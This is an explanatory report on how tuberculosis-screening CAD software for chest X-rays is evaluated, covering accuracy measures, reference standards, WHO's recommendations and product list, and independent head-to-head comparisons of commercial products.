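# Independent benchmarking of tuberculosis screening software and its lessons for evaluating AI models

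## How the software reads an X-ray and how its accuracy is measured

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for tuberculosis reads a digital chest X-ray and gives it a score for signs of the disease. Health programmes use the score to decide who should have a laboratory test. The software appeared around 2010, and in 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted it as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. By 2023 at least 17 products had a CE mark, which indicates that a product conforms to European rules (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software for interpreting chest X-ray*, 2023).

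Outside researchers have repeatedly compared these products head to head on X-rays the vendors had not seen. Few other kinds of commercial AI have been tested this way. The experience is relevant to the newer problem of how outsiders can test general AI models, such as large language models, when developers release new versions faster than anyone can validate them.

### Why programmes X-ray people who feel well

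Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease, mostly of the lungs, that drugs can usually cure. WHO estimates that 10.6 million people fell ill with it in 2025 and 1.13 million died (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million people, so about 2.2 million were either undiagnosed or diagnosed but not reported.

Many people with undiagnosed tuberculosis do not feel ill enough to see a doctor. National prevalence surveys examine a sample of the population whatever their state of health. Across 33 African and Asian countries, according to Creswell and colleagues, 30–79% of the people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis in these surveys reported no symptoms and were found only because of their X-ray. *Estimating the contribution of subclinical tuberculosis disease to transmission* (2023) pooled 15 surveys and put the share at 58%, with a prediction interval of 29–82%,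 the range in which a new survey's result would be expected to fall. Some of that spread may come from definitions, since the field has no standard list of the symptoms that count, as Ruswa, Gunther and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asymptomatic Tuberculosis in the Namibia National Tuberculosis Prevalence Survey*. In a review cited by Nathavitharana, Yoon and colleagues (2019) in *Guidance for Studies Evaluating the Accuracy of Tuberculosis Triage Tests*, asking about a cough of more than two weeks finds 25–50% of lung cases, while asking about any symptom finds 77–84%. The broader question also flags around three in ten people without the disease.

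People trained to read X-rays are scarce where tuberculosis is common. In 2022, the public sector in Adamawa State, Nigeria, had two certified radiologists for about 4.5 million people. Readers also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of the same X-ray.

Testing everyone's sputum, the mucus people cough up from the lungs, without an X-ray first is slow and expensive. Nathavitharana and colleagues cite a simulation with South African data in which CAD software sorted patients before the laboratory test. The cost per person fell from $13.09 to $6.72, and the number of patients a site could handle in a day rose from 45 to 113.

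### From image to treatment

A radiographer takes a digital X-ray and sends the file to the software, which runs on the vendor's cloud server or on a local computer. The software returns an abnormality score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product, often with a heat map of the suspicious areas. A higher score means the image looks more like tuberculosis. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 out of 100 does not mean the person has a 60% chance of being ill.

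The screening programme sets a threshold and refers everyone who scores above it for a confirmatory test, usually a molecular test on sputum. If that test is positive, the patient starts treatment, sometimes after a further test for drug resistance. If it is negative, staff look for another cause of the abnormal image, though a clinician who still suspects tuberculosis may treat the patient for it anyway. People who score below the threshold normally give no sputum. Lowering the threshold finds more cases but also sends more healthy people for testing. Some vendors supply a default threshold, while others let the buyer choose one, which may require local data.

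The same software can be used for triage or screening, which WHO's 2021 guideline treats separately. Triage sorts people who come to a health facility with symptoms or risk factors, while screening looks for tuberculosis in people who have not sought care. Typically, 10 to 20% of a triage population has tuberculosis, compared with less than 5% of a screening population. Screening also finds disease at an earlier stage, when the marks on the X-ray are fainter, so a threshold that works for triage may miss more cases in screening. Missing a case also has different ethical implications when the person came seeking help.

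WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) drops the word "triage" and treats both jobs as screening, but of different populations. Under these profiles, anyone with symptoms goes straight to a diagnostic test without screening. Most published studies of CAD software use the older distinction between triage and screening, and their results are hard to interpret without it.

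### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without tuberculosis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have tuberculosis. Neither sensitivity nor specificity measures this share, which depends heavily on how common the disease is.

Take 1,000 people, of whom 2% have tuberculosis, and software with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Of the 20 people with the disease, the software flags 18 and misses 2. Of the 980 without it, the software clears 686 and flags 294. The programme therefore refers 312 people to find 18 cases, and about 6% of those it refers have the disease. The same software gives these results in other populations, if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

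| Share with tuberculosis | Cases found | Cases missed | False referrals | Share of referred people who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 297 | 2.9% |
| 2% | 18 | 2 | 294 | 5.8% |
| 15% | 135 | 15 | 255 | 34.6% |

The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who do not have the disease, is 99.7% in the 2% example. This is less impressive than it seems, because clearing all 1,000 people without screening them would give 98%.

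Sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and the patients studied. A study that compares very sick hospital patients with healthy volunteers will make almost any test look good, because it leaves out the hard cases in between. Nathavitharana and colleagues warn against this error, known as spectrum bias, and advise researchers to enrol consecutive or randomly chosen patients in the kind of place where the test will be used.

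### Why equal AUCs can hide different results

Each threshold gives one pair of values for sensitivity and specificity. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all the pairs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of people without the disease who are flagged on the horizontal. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the software flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everyone. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, the chance that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

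The AUC depends only on the order in which the software ranks people. Suppose a product reaches 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at a threshold of 50, and an update then multiplies every score by 0.8. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold of 50 now flags only people who would have scored at least 62.5 before the update. If that stricter setting gave 80% sensitivity and 82% specificity, a programme that kept its threshold at 50 would find 16 of its 20 cases instead of 18, and its false referrals would fall from 294 to about 176. Lowering the threshold to 40 would restore the original sensitivity and specificity.

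A new threshold cannot always undo the change, because ROC curves with different shapes can have the same area under them. For example, two versions might have ROC curves that each consist of two straight lines. The first curve bends at 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the second at 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Both have an AUC of exactly 0.80. A programme that requires 90% sensitivity gets 70% specificity from the first version but only 30% from the second, which in the 1,000-person example means 686 false referrals instead of 294.

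These numbers are invented, but the problem is familiar to users. Creswell and colleagues report that programmes in South Africa and Bangladesh found that both the spread of scores and the best threshold differed between products and between versions of the same product. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by fixing sensitivity, commonly at 90%, and comparing each product's specificity at that level, as WHO did for its 2021 guideline.

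### Culture and Xpert as reference standards

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing who has tuberculosis. Researchers rely on a reference standard, a test whose result they treat as the truth, but both of the usual tests are sometimes wrong.

Culture means growing the bacteria from a sputum sample in a laboratory, which takes weeks. Nathavitharana and colleagues recommend culture in liquid medium as the main reference standard. Its errors are mostly missed cases. Some people cannot cough up sputum, and people with early disease may have few bacteria in it. Other microbes can also overgrow the sample and spoil the result. In *Waste to worth* (2025), a study of people who had already tested positive for drug-resistant tuberculosis on a molecular test, contamination spoiled the first diagnostic culture for 66 of 650 people. Sixty of them gave another sample, and the repeat culture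 grew the bacteria for 39. Worldwide, 38% of reported tuberculosis cases have no bacteriological confirmation, according to *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026).

When CAD software flags someone who has tuberculosis but whose culture is negative, researchers count the result as a false alarm, which makes specificity look lower than it is. Sensitivity can look higher than it is, because researchers calculate it only among people with a positive culture, who probably have more bacteria and more visible disease than the people whom culture misses.

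Xpert is an automated molecular test that detects the bacteria's DNA in sputum within hours. Its newer cartridge, Xpert Ultra, detects smaller amounts. Dorman and colleagues compared the two against culture in a study across several countries, *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for detection of Mycobacterium tuberculosis and rifampicin resistance* (2018), and found that Ultra was more sensitive but less specific. The review *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for Tuberculosis Testing in Children* (2019) gives the study's figures as 88% sensitivity for Ultra and 83% for Xpert, and 96% specificity for Ultra and 98% for Xpert. Many of the false positives probably come from the DNA of dead bacteria left over from an earlier, treated episode. This is a problem for CAD studies because old tuberculosis can also scar the lungs. If the software flags the scar and Ultra detects the leftover DNA, the study counts a correct detection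 even though both results are wrong.

When only 2% of people have the disease, a false-positive rate of a few per cent can produce more false positives than there are real cases. At the 95.6% specificity estimated for Ultra in clinics, testing everyone in the 1,000-person example would produce about 43 false positives, compared with 20 real cases. The clinic figure seems too low for screening, however. *Mind the Clinic-Community Gap* (2025) reports 99.4% specificity in a Ugandan community where teams tested all adults, which would mean about 6 false positives in the example.

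The Ugandan figure rises to 99.9% if a "trace" result, Ultra's lowest category of positive, counts as negative. It is hard to say whether it should. The review *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* (2026) notes that in one Ugandan screening study, only 14% of people with a trace result had a positive culture at the start. Yet among those who went untreated, the cumulative hazard of tuberculosis reached 33% after two years, compared with 3% in people with a negative Ultra result. Trace results are also hard to interpret in clinics. *Prevalence and Predictors of Tuberculosis in Adults and Adolescents With Sputum Trace* (2026) found that 20% were culture-positive at enrolment, but doctors judged that 48% needed treatment within three months. A CAD product's measured accuracy can therefore change with the rule for trace results, even if the software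 stays the same. It can also change if only some of the people screened get the reference test, an error called verification bias.

### WHO's targets of 2014 and 2025

A target product profile is WHO's statement of the minimum and preferred performance for a type of test. WHO agreed on its first profiles for tuberculosis tests in April 2014. For a triage test, the minimum was 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for tuberculosis of the lungs, and the preferred level was 95% and 80% for any form of the disease. Most studies of CAD software still measure products against the 90/70 minimum, including studies of people who had no symptoms.

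In August 2025 WHO replaced that target with profiles meant for wider screening in populations with less tuberculosis. Modellers at the University of Amsterdam derived the profiles' minimum and optimal values from two requirements. The whole screening process, including the final diagnostic test, should find at least 60% of the cases in the population. At least 5% of the people referred for diagnosis should have the disease, because researchers have evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups with roughly that prevalence. The minimum values should meet both requirements where 1% of people have tuberculosis, and the optimal values should meet them where 0.25% do.

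| Type of screening test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity and high specificity, used alone | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| High sensitivity, used with a second screening test | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| High specificity, used alone | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

At the minimum values, the high-specificity test falls short of its goal because the testing chain finds only 50% of cases. WHO keeps it as an option for places that current tools do not reach, provided it is cheap and easy to use. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no hypothetical test in the model met the requirements, either alone or paired with another.

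A CAD product that just meets the 2014 minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity is now ten points of specificity below the minimum for a test used alone, though it would still qualify as one of two tests used together. The stricter figure makes sense at 1% prevalence, where only 2.9% of the people referred by such a product have the disease. Raising specificity to 80% brings the share to 4.3%, close to the 5% that WHO wants. WHO calls the criteria indicative and does not plan a separate profile for CAD software, so a product does not pass or fail on these numbers alone.

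### What makes an evaluation independent

Vendors can make their software look more accurate than it is by choosing test images that resemble its training data or by training it on the test images themselves. WHO therefore considers it essential that developers have no access to the X-rays used for evaluation. Researchers store these X-rays, along with known sputum results, in test libraries.

Someone who runs the software and already knows the sputum results can also try several thresholds and report the one that gives the best accuracy, so Nathavitharana and colleagues want late-stage studies to fix the threshold in advance. Finally, the evaluators need the right to publish whatever they find, since a vendor that can block publication could hide a poor result.

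Studies meet these conditions to different degrees. According to Creswell and colleagues, several early programmes adjusted their thresholds in close collaboration with the developers. That is a sensible way to run a programme, but the resulting accuracy figures are weaker evidence of how the product would perform elsewhere without the developers' help. Even when researchers choose the X-rays and hold the sputum results themselves, cloud processing gives the vendor a copy of the images. To keep the library usable for the next comparison, the researchers then need a contract that forbids the vendor from reusing the images, or a version of the software that runs offline.

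## What WHO has approved and on what evidence

In 2021, WHO recommended CAD software as a class after evaluating three products. In 2025, it named six products that met its performance standards, after an assessment that any manufacturer could ask to join.

### Three products, three evaluations

WHO's first decision came when programmes were missing many patients. In 2019, health services diagnosed and treated 7.1 million of the estimated 10 million people who fell ill, according to *WHO recommends CAD with chest x-rays to fight tuberculosis*, Morton's trade-press account of WHO officials presenting the new guideline to radiologists.

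An earlier WHO assessment had called for tests on X-ray libraries that developers could not access and that came from people like those a programme would examine. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports that a search found three independent evaluations of this kind. Each covered CAD4TB version 6 (Delft Imaging), Lunit INSIGHT CXR (Lunit) and qXR version 2 (Qure.ai). These were the only products with a CE mark by January 2020, so they were not selected for being the strongest.

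WHO's guideline panel, a group of outside experts, saw the results without the brand names. For each product, the evaluators chose the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity for laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and compared its specificity at that threshold with the accuracy of human readers in the same study.

The evaluators chose the 90% themselves, and they could find the threshold that reached it only because they knew who had tuberculosis. A clinic can't use that figure to work out which threshold would reach 90% among its own patients.

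The comparison with human readers is harder to interpret, because an evaluator cannot set readers' sensitivity to 90% by adjusting a threshold. Suppose that readers have 85% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and the software has 90% and 50%. Among 1,000 people, 20 of them with tuberculosis, the readers find 17 cases and refer 392 healthy people for laboratory tests. The software finds 18 cases and refers 490 healthy people. Whether finding one more case is worth testing 98 more healthy people depends on what the programme can afford.

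### From overlapping ranges to "little difference"

WHO did not combine the results into a single estimate, citing methodological challenges without listing them. A combined estimate would be hard to interpret because the evaluations took place in different populations and settings, where the same product can perform differently, and because an average across the three products would not describe any one of them.

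WHO instead reported the lowest and highest values for the software and for the readers. Both varied across settings, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. The panel concluded from this that "there is little difference between the two", and that CAD software could be considered accurate compared with human readers.

That inference is weak because two ranges can overlap whether or not one method is consistently better. In the invented example below, the software and the readers have the same sensitivity. In both scenarios, the software's specificity ranges from 30% to 65%, and the readers' from 40% to 75%.

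| Evaluation | Human readers | Software, scenario 1 | Software, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| C | 75% | 65% | 30% |

In scenario 1, the software's specificity is ten percentage points lower than the readers' everywhere, which at 2% prevalence means 98 more false referrals for every 1,000 people. In scenario 2, the software beats the readers in two places and does very badly in the third. A programme manager would want to know which scenario is true but couldn't tell from the ranges, which are identical in both.

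Adding evaluations also never narrows a range; it either widens the range or leaves it unchanged. Ranges therefore become more likely to overlap as researchers do more studies, which makes it easier to satisfy a rule that counts overlapping ranges as similar. By contrast, an ordinary pooled estimate usually becomes more precise with more studies.

The natural alternative is to compare software with readers within each evaluation, then check whether the differences are in the same direction. The data for this existed, since the same studies had tested both. Three evaluations would still have been a small sample, and any difference in sensitivity would have complicated the comparison of specificities.

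The panel could still be right to recommend the software, because software somewhat worse than a radiologist can be useful where there is no radiologist. Panel members noted that in many places general practitioners or other staff with no special training in radiology read the X-rays, and that they may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations. If so, the evaluations understate how well the software compares with the readers in those places. This is plausible, but the evaluations did not test such readers. The panel also expected the software to let programmes X-ray more people, and thought this could make access to care more equal.

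However, software that looks only for tuberculosis will miss a tumour or an enlarged heart that a person reading the X-ray may notice, which the panel counted as the one clear drawback. The panel had no data on how well the products could tell one lung disease from another.

### A conditional recommendation

The recommendation applies to people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO already recommends screening for tuberculosis. Under it, programmes "may" use CAD software in place of human readers for both screening and triage. WHO (2021) classed the recommendation as conditional, meaning it expects this to suit many settings but not all. WHO also rated the certainty of the evidence as low, which in its grading system means that the true accuracy could differ substantially from the estimates.

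For comparison, WHO's next screening recommendation, to ask people with HIV about four symptoms, is strong, with moderate certainty of evidence. The rating for CAD software has hardly changed since 2021. A WHO guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses (2025) repeats the CAD recommendation in the same words and still calls it conditional. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the policy and the research behind it, describes the certainty as low to moderate.

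WHO's recommendation may not hold for people whom doctors diagnose without a positive test, because the panel looked only at laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. It also may not hold for tuberculosis entirely outside the lungs. It covers digital X-rays taken from the front or the back, but not from the side or at an angle. It is unknown whether the recommendation extends to film X-rays, which matters for clinics that still have older machines.

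### The clause for other brands

WHO extended its recommendation to any brand of CAD software that "external validation" showed to be not inferior to the products the panel had reviewed. Other companies were selling similar software by the time the guideline came out, and limiting the recommendation to three products would have excluded them. Recommending everything sold as CAD software would have included products that nobody had tested.

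In a statistical test of non-inferiority, researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest loss of performance they would accept. They then estimate the difference between the new product and the old one, with a confidence interval. The new product passes if even the unfavourable end of the interval lies within the margin. Suppose the new product's specificity is 5 percentage points lower than the old one's, with a confidence interval from 1 to 9 points lower. It passes if the margin is 10 points and fails if the margin is 5, so the result depends largely on the researchers' choice of margin.

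WHO did not specify the margin in the clause, or whether it should apply to specificity at 90% sensitivity, the AUC or some other measure. It also did not say who should do the checking, so a health ministry, a university or a consultant paid by the vendor could each claim to have carried out an external validation.

It is also unclear which of the three products a new product had to match. Suppose that on one set of X-rays, at 90% sensitivity, the three have specificities of 40%, 55% and 65%, and the new product has 48%. Ignoring statistical uncertainty, with a 5-point margin the new product is non-inferior to the weakest of the three but not to the other two. A buyer could not tell from the panel's evidence which product was which, because the results were given as ranges with the brand names removed.

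The panel reviewed particular versions, such as CAD4TB version 6, but the clause refers to "software brands", which might suggest that a brand that has passed stays covered through all its updates. A later version can differ from the reviewed one as much as a competitor's product does.

A strict evaluator would therefore treat each version as a new product and test it against the 2020 versions on the same X-rays, because specificity depends too much on the population for a new result to be compared with the published figures. The evaluator would need working copies of software that its makers had since replaced, and if the new product came from another company, those makers would be its competitors. Comparing each version only with the previous one is easier, but small losses can add up. If the margin is 5 points of specificity and four successive updates each lose 5 points, every update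 passes (again leaving uncertainty aside), but specificity falls by 20 points, for example from 60% to 40%. At 2% prevalence, that means 196 more false referrals per 1,000 people screened.

### The 2024 call and the six products of 2025

Four years after the recommendation, WHO took on the job of checking the software itself. According to its June 2025 announcement, reposted by the European AIDS Treatment Group (EATG) as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), it did so because all three of the original products had new versions and many new brands had come on the market.

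In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software. FIND, a Geneva-based non-profit that works on diagnostic tests, assessed the products on its own validation platform. WHO's Technical Advisory Group on tuberculosis diagnostics, a panel of outside experts, considered the results at a meeting in Geneva in January 2025 and decided that six products met WHO's performance standards for screening people aged 15 and over. WHO published the decision in June, more than five years after the cut-off date for the products in the first review.

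The six include CAD4TB from Delft Imaging, one of the original three brands, and Genki, a newcomer from the Indian company DeepTek, according to Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026). At least 17 products already had a CE mark in 2023, so most of the market is not on the list. A missing product did not necessarily fail, because manufacturers had to apply and its maker may not have done so.

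FIND's platform holds chest X-rays with identifying details removed. Most come from low- and middle-income countries, where programmes mainly use the software. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes how FIND links the images to clinical information, laboratory tests and expert judgement as reference standards. This breadth is useful, but a product's measured accuracy will depend on which standard the evaluators use. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2025) describes the collection as a resource for evaluating both screening and triage.

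A shared platform removes one weakness of the 2021 evidence. Because one evaluator runs every product on the same images, differences between study populations can no longer be mistaken for differences between products. But every product's result then depends on one collection of images. If it has too few X-rays from groups such as older people or people who have had tuberculosis before, the evaluation will not reliably show how well any product works for them.

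WHO set out the decision in *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), a policy statement that consists mostly of FIND's report. The report gives separate results for screening in the community and in health facilities, which roughly match the older categories of screening and triage. DeepTek (2025) reports that its software met the standards in both settings.

The arrangement kept the decision away from the vendors, but the evaluator and the judges were not entirely separate. The advisory group included Heidi Albert, who works for FIND in South Africa. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it would give no manufacturer an obvious advantage. But FIND ran the tests, and unless Albert stood aside for this item, she helped decide whether they were good enough.

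"Approved" is also a looser term here than it is for a medicine, because WHO does not license products for sale; national and regional regulators do. WHO's announcement uses the word "approving", DeepTek calls the outcome a recommendation, and the review *A Year in Review on Tuberculosis and Non-tuberculous Mycobacteria Disease* (2026) says WHO endorsed the six. The policy statement carries WHO's standard disclaimer that naming a product does not imply a preference for it over similar ones. The safest reading is that the six passed a test of accuracy in adults and older adolescents. Their listing does not rank them against one another or show that they reach the 80% specificity that WHO's target product profiles, published two months later, set for a sensitive test used alone.

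### Why children are excluded

Both of WHO's decisions apply only to people aged 15 and older. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* points out that children with tuberculosis tend to have swollen lymph nodes inside the chest and faint or non-specific changes in the lungs, which are harder to detect than the cavities common in adults. The review adds that there is too little evidence on how accurate the software is in children and whether using it improves their care. Many children also cannot cough up sputum, which makes laboratory confirmation difficult, so it is harder to assemble a collection of X-rays with reliable diagnoses.

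Vendors are less cautious. In the press release announcing WHO's decision, DeepTek also advertises its software's ability to read X-rays of children from the age of four as a "key differentiator". A buyer could easily assume that the decision covers this use too, along with the 21 other abnormalities that DeepTek says its software identifies. Detecting other abnormalities may address the 2021 panel's concern about software that detects only tuberculosis, but the assessment that led to WHO's list was about tuberculosis screening.

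### Prequalification and later versions

The list of six products does not seem to have grown since June 2025. In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which negotiates prices for health programmes in poorer countries, still referred to the same six. In 2026 WHO added a second stage of review by opening its prequalification programme to CAD software as a pilot.

Prequalification checks whether a health product meets international standards of quality, safety and performance. United Nations agencies, donors and national authorities consult the resulting list when deciding what to buy, according to Europa Press's *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos* (2026). WHO (2026) announced the expansion on 25 September, along with the addition of contraceptives such as condoms and intrauterine devices.

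Only products that have already passed WHO's policy assessment can apply for the new stage, prequalification, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, and eligibility does not guarantee that WHO will accept the application. A company outside the six therefore has to wait for another policy assessment before it can apply, however accurate its software is.

The programme does give WHO a way to deal with updates, which the 2021 clause did not. In April, WHO (2026) began recruiting experts to examine manufacturers' technical files and their requests to change products already on the list. Under WHO's draft specification for CAD software, *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, products must meet minimum performance requirements, and WHO will remove those that do not comply.

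Updates will reach clinics in the meantime. In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Unitaid, a global health agency hosted by WHO, announced price agreements with DeepTek and Delft Imaging. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 countries can now pay $2,500 to $2,850 a year for the software on each X-ray machine, compared with $7,000 to $12,000 before. The fee includes updates, and buyers can sign up for three years. A programme that chooses one of the six products because of FIND's results may be running a different version before its contract ends. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* advises programmes to keep track of the version they use and recheck its performance after any substantial update.

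## Comparisons of competing products on the same X-rays

WHO does not rank the six products on its list, so a buyer who wants to know which is most accurate needs an independent study that tested competing products on the same X-rays. Qin, Sander and colleagues (2019), in *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, tested three products and knew of no earlier published study that had compared several systems in several populations. Larger comparisons have followed, including one from South Africa that has the most current detail on vendor safeguards.

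### Twelve products in South Africa

*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) used X-rays from South Africa's 2017–2019 national survey, which had screened 35,191 people aged 15 and over. The X-rays came from 258 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and a random sample of 516 people whose sputum tests had found no tuberculosis. A positive culture or a positive Xpert Ultra result counted as tuberculosis, but a trace Ultra result counted only if the culture was also positive.

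Tuberculosis cases are scarce in a survey, so it makes sense to use all of them and only some of the people without the disease. This does not affect sensitivity or specificity, but it inflates positive predictive value. A third of the sample had tuberculosis, compared with about 2% of the survey participants who had symptoms or a suspicious X-ray. The people without tuberculosis were also hard to classify, because the survey collected sputum only from people with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray, and survey doctors had marked 61% of the X-rays from this disease-free group as suggestive of tuberculosis.

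The researchers stored the images and installed the software on a server of the Stop TB Partnership, an international organisation in Geneva. They used a Google cloud server for products that needed more computing power. The developers received no images or results except four trial files, which were used to check whether the software could open the images and were excluded from the sample. The software had no clinical information about the patients, and nobody trained or adjusted it on South African images beforehand. Other researchers can request the anonymised data but not the X-rays, which the partnership keeps for future product tests.

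The researchers invited 13 companies in 2021. JLK, RadiSen and VUNO declined, and the makers of Xvision and Nexus asked to join, so the comparison included 12 products.

| Product | AUC | Specificity at about 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 0.902 | 67.7% |
| Nexus CXR | 0.897 | 67.1% |
| qXR | 0.878 | 62.3% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.865 | 62.7% |
| Xvision | 0.861 | 58.6% |
| ChestEye | 0.84–0.86 | 61.3% |
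| InferRead | 0.84–0.86 | 54.9% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84–0.86 | 55.7% |
| Genki | 0.84–0.86 | 54.5% |
| TiSepX-TB | below 0.80 | 48.0% |
| XrayAME | below 0.80 | 36.9% |
| RADIFY | below 0.80 | 32.5% |

The last two products, XrayAME and RADIFY, had no threshold that gave 90% sensitivity. Their closest settings gave 88.4% and 82.6%, respectively, which makes their specificities look better than they should in comparison with the other products. No product reached WHO's old target of 70% specificity, though the target was within the margins of error for Lunit and Nexus. At these settings, out of every 100 people without tuberculosis, Genki would refer about 13 more for testing than Lunit.

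All 12 products read the same X-rays, so an unusually hard set of images would lower every score. A test that pairs the results image by image accounts for this, and it can detect smaller differences than checking whether confidence intervals overlap. The interval for Lunit's AUC (0.879 to 0.926) overlaps the one for qXR (0.853 to 0.904), yet the difference between the two products is statistically significant. Lunit was significantly better than every product except Nexus, and Nexus was significantly better than every product except Lunit and qXR. XrayAME and RADIFY were significantly worse than the other ten.

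The products in the middle of the table may still differ. Qin and colleagues warn that they had 258 cases and would have needed 291 to allow for comparing so many products, so a lack of significant differences could reflect the small sample. Conversely, some of the narrower differences they call significant might not pass a stricter correction. They divided the significance level of 0.05 by 12, the number of products, to get 0.0042. But 12 products make 66 pairs, and dividing by 66 would give about 0.0008.

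The products also came from different years. Nexus joined in December 2023, right after it went on sale, while the researchers had approached most of its competitors in 2021. Its second place therefore partly reflects a comparison of a new product with older ones.

### Four other comparisons

Researchers have compared products on four other sets of X-rays. The sets differ in who the patients were and in how strictly vendors were excluded from the evaluation.

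| X-rays from | People | Share with tuberculosis | Population | Products | Who ran the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 774 | 33% | Survey participants with symptoms or a suspicious X-ray | 12 | Evaluators |
| Dhaka | 23,954 | 15% | People at three screening centres, nearly all with symptoms | 5 | Evaluators, with CAD4TB in the cloud |
| Viet Nam | 1,032 | 13% | People at mobile screening events, mostly 55 or older | 12 | Evaluators for 3 products, vendors for 9 |
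| US-bound migrants | 1,769 | 30% | Applicants screened in 18 countries, few with symptoms | 3 | Evaluators, offline |
| Seven countries | 3,901 | about 23% | Outpatients with at least two weeks of cough | 7 | Evaluators |

The study in Dhaka, Bangladesh, is by far the largest. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (*Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis*, 2020) included nearly everyone aged 15 or over who came to three screening centres between 2014 and 2016. All of them had an X-ray and an Xpert test, whatever the X-ray showed, so the researchers did not have to guess about people who were never tested. But Xpert was the only reference standard, so they counted people with a negative Xpert but a positive culture as healthy.

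At 90% sensitivity, specificity was 74.3% for qXR, 72.9% for CAD4TB, 67.2% for Lunit, 62.1% for InferRead and 61.1% for JF CXR-1. Three local radiologists, with one, six and ten years of experience, had shared the reading of the same X-rays. When every X-ray they had marked as at least possible tuberculosis was counted as positive, their sensitivity was 88.5% and their specificity 62.5%. With thresholds set to match that sensitivity, all five products were more specific than the radiologists, by 14 percentage points for qXR but less than 2 for JF CXR-1.

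Developers were somewhat more involved in this study than in the South African one. They checked a small sample of the images for quality, and CAD4TB ran in the cloud while the other four products ran on the Stop TB Partnership's server. None of the developers received the patients' test results, and the partnership again kept the images for future evaluations.

Vendors had a much larger role in the Vietnamese study. For *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) ran qXR, CAD4TB and Genki themselves. They sent the X-rays to the companies behind the other nine products, which returned their scores within a week. The researchers acknowledged that a company could have had its own radiologists read the images and then adjusted the scores. They thought this unlikely, but reported the two groups of products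 separately. Two of the nine companies returned scores with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance, so having the images did not help those two.

After scoring the products, the researchers gave all 12 companies the Xpert results and other clinical data to train their software on. This may well have improved the products and may have helped persuade companies to take part, but it also means that nobody can use these X-rays to fairly test those companies' later versions.

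The Viet Nam study added a useful comparison with two human readers of different experience. One had worked for over 30 years at a lung hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, and the other for five years in a province with less tuberculosis. The first had 95.5% sensitivity and 42.2% specificity, and the second had 82.0% and 57.1%. The researchers set each product's threshold to match one reader's sensitivity and then compared specificities. No product was significantly more specific than the experienced reader, and six were significantly less specific. qXR, CAD4TB and Lunit were significantly more specific than the less experienced reader, at 65–66%.

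WHO's panel thought that readers in ordinary clinics might be less skilled than those in its evaluations. The Vietnamese result fits that idea, although it is based on one more experienced reader and one less experienced reader. Codlin and colleagues say that the less experienced reader is more like the radiologists they employ at screening events, and that staff in smaller clinics may be even less skilled.

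### The products behind WHO's 2021 decision

*Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) names the products in the study of migrants, one of the evaluations that WHO's panel saw without brand names. The researchers used X-rays that the International Organization for Migration had taken of people moving to the United States. They ran the software offline on the organization's server, and no vendor had ever received the images.

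At about 90% sensitivity, Lunit had a specificity of 54.5%, qXR 32.4% and CAD4TB 23.0%. WHO recommended CAD software as a class, but on these images Lunit cleared more than twice as many people without tuberculosis as CAD4TB. Lunit's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for qXR and 0.71 for CAD4TB, a lead too large to be due to chance. FIND ran the same three versions on its own images from six screening studies and found the same ranking, with AUCs of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.76. Their confidence intervals overlapped, but Lunit was clearly more specific than CAD4TB at 90% sensitivity.

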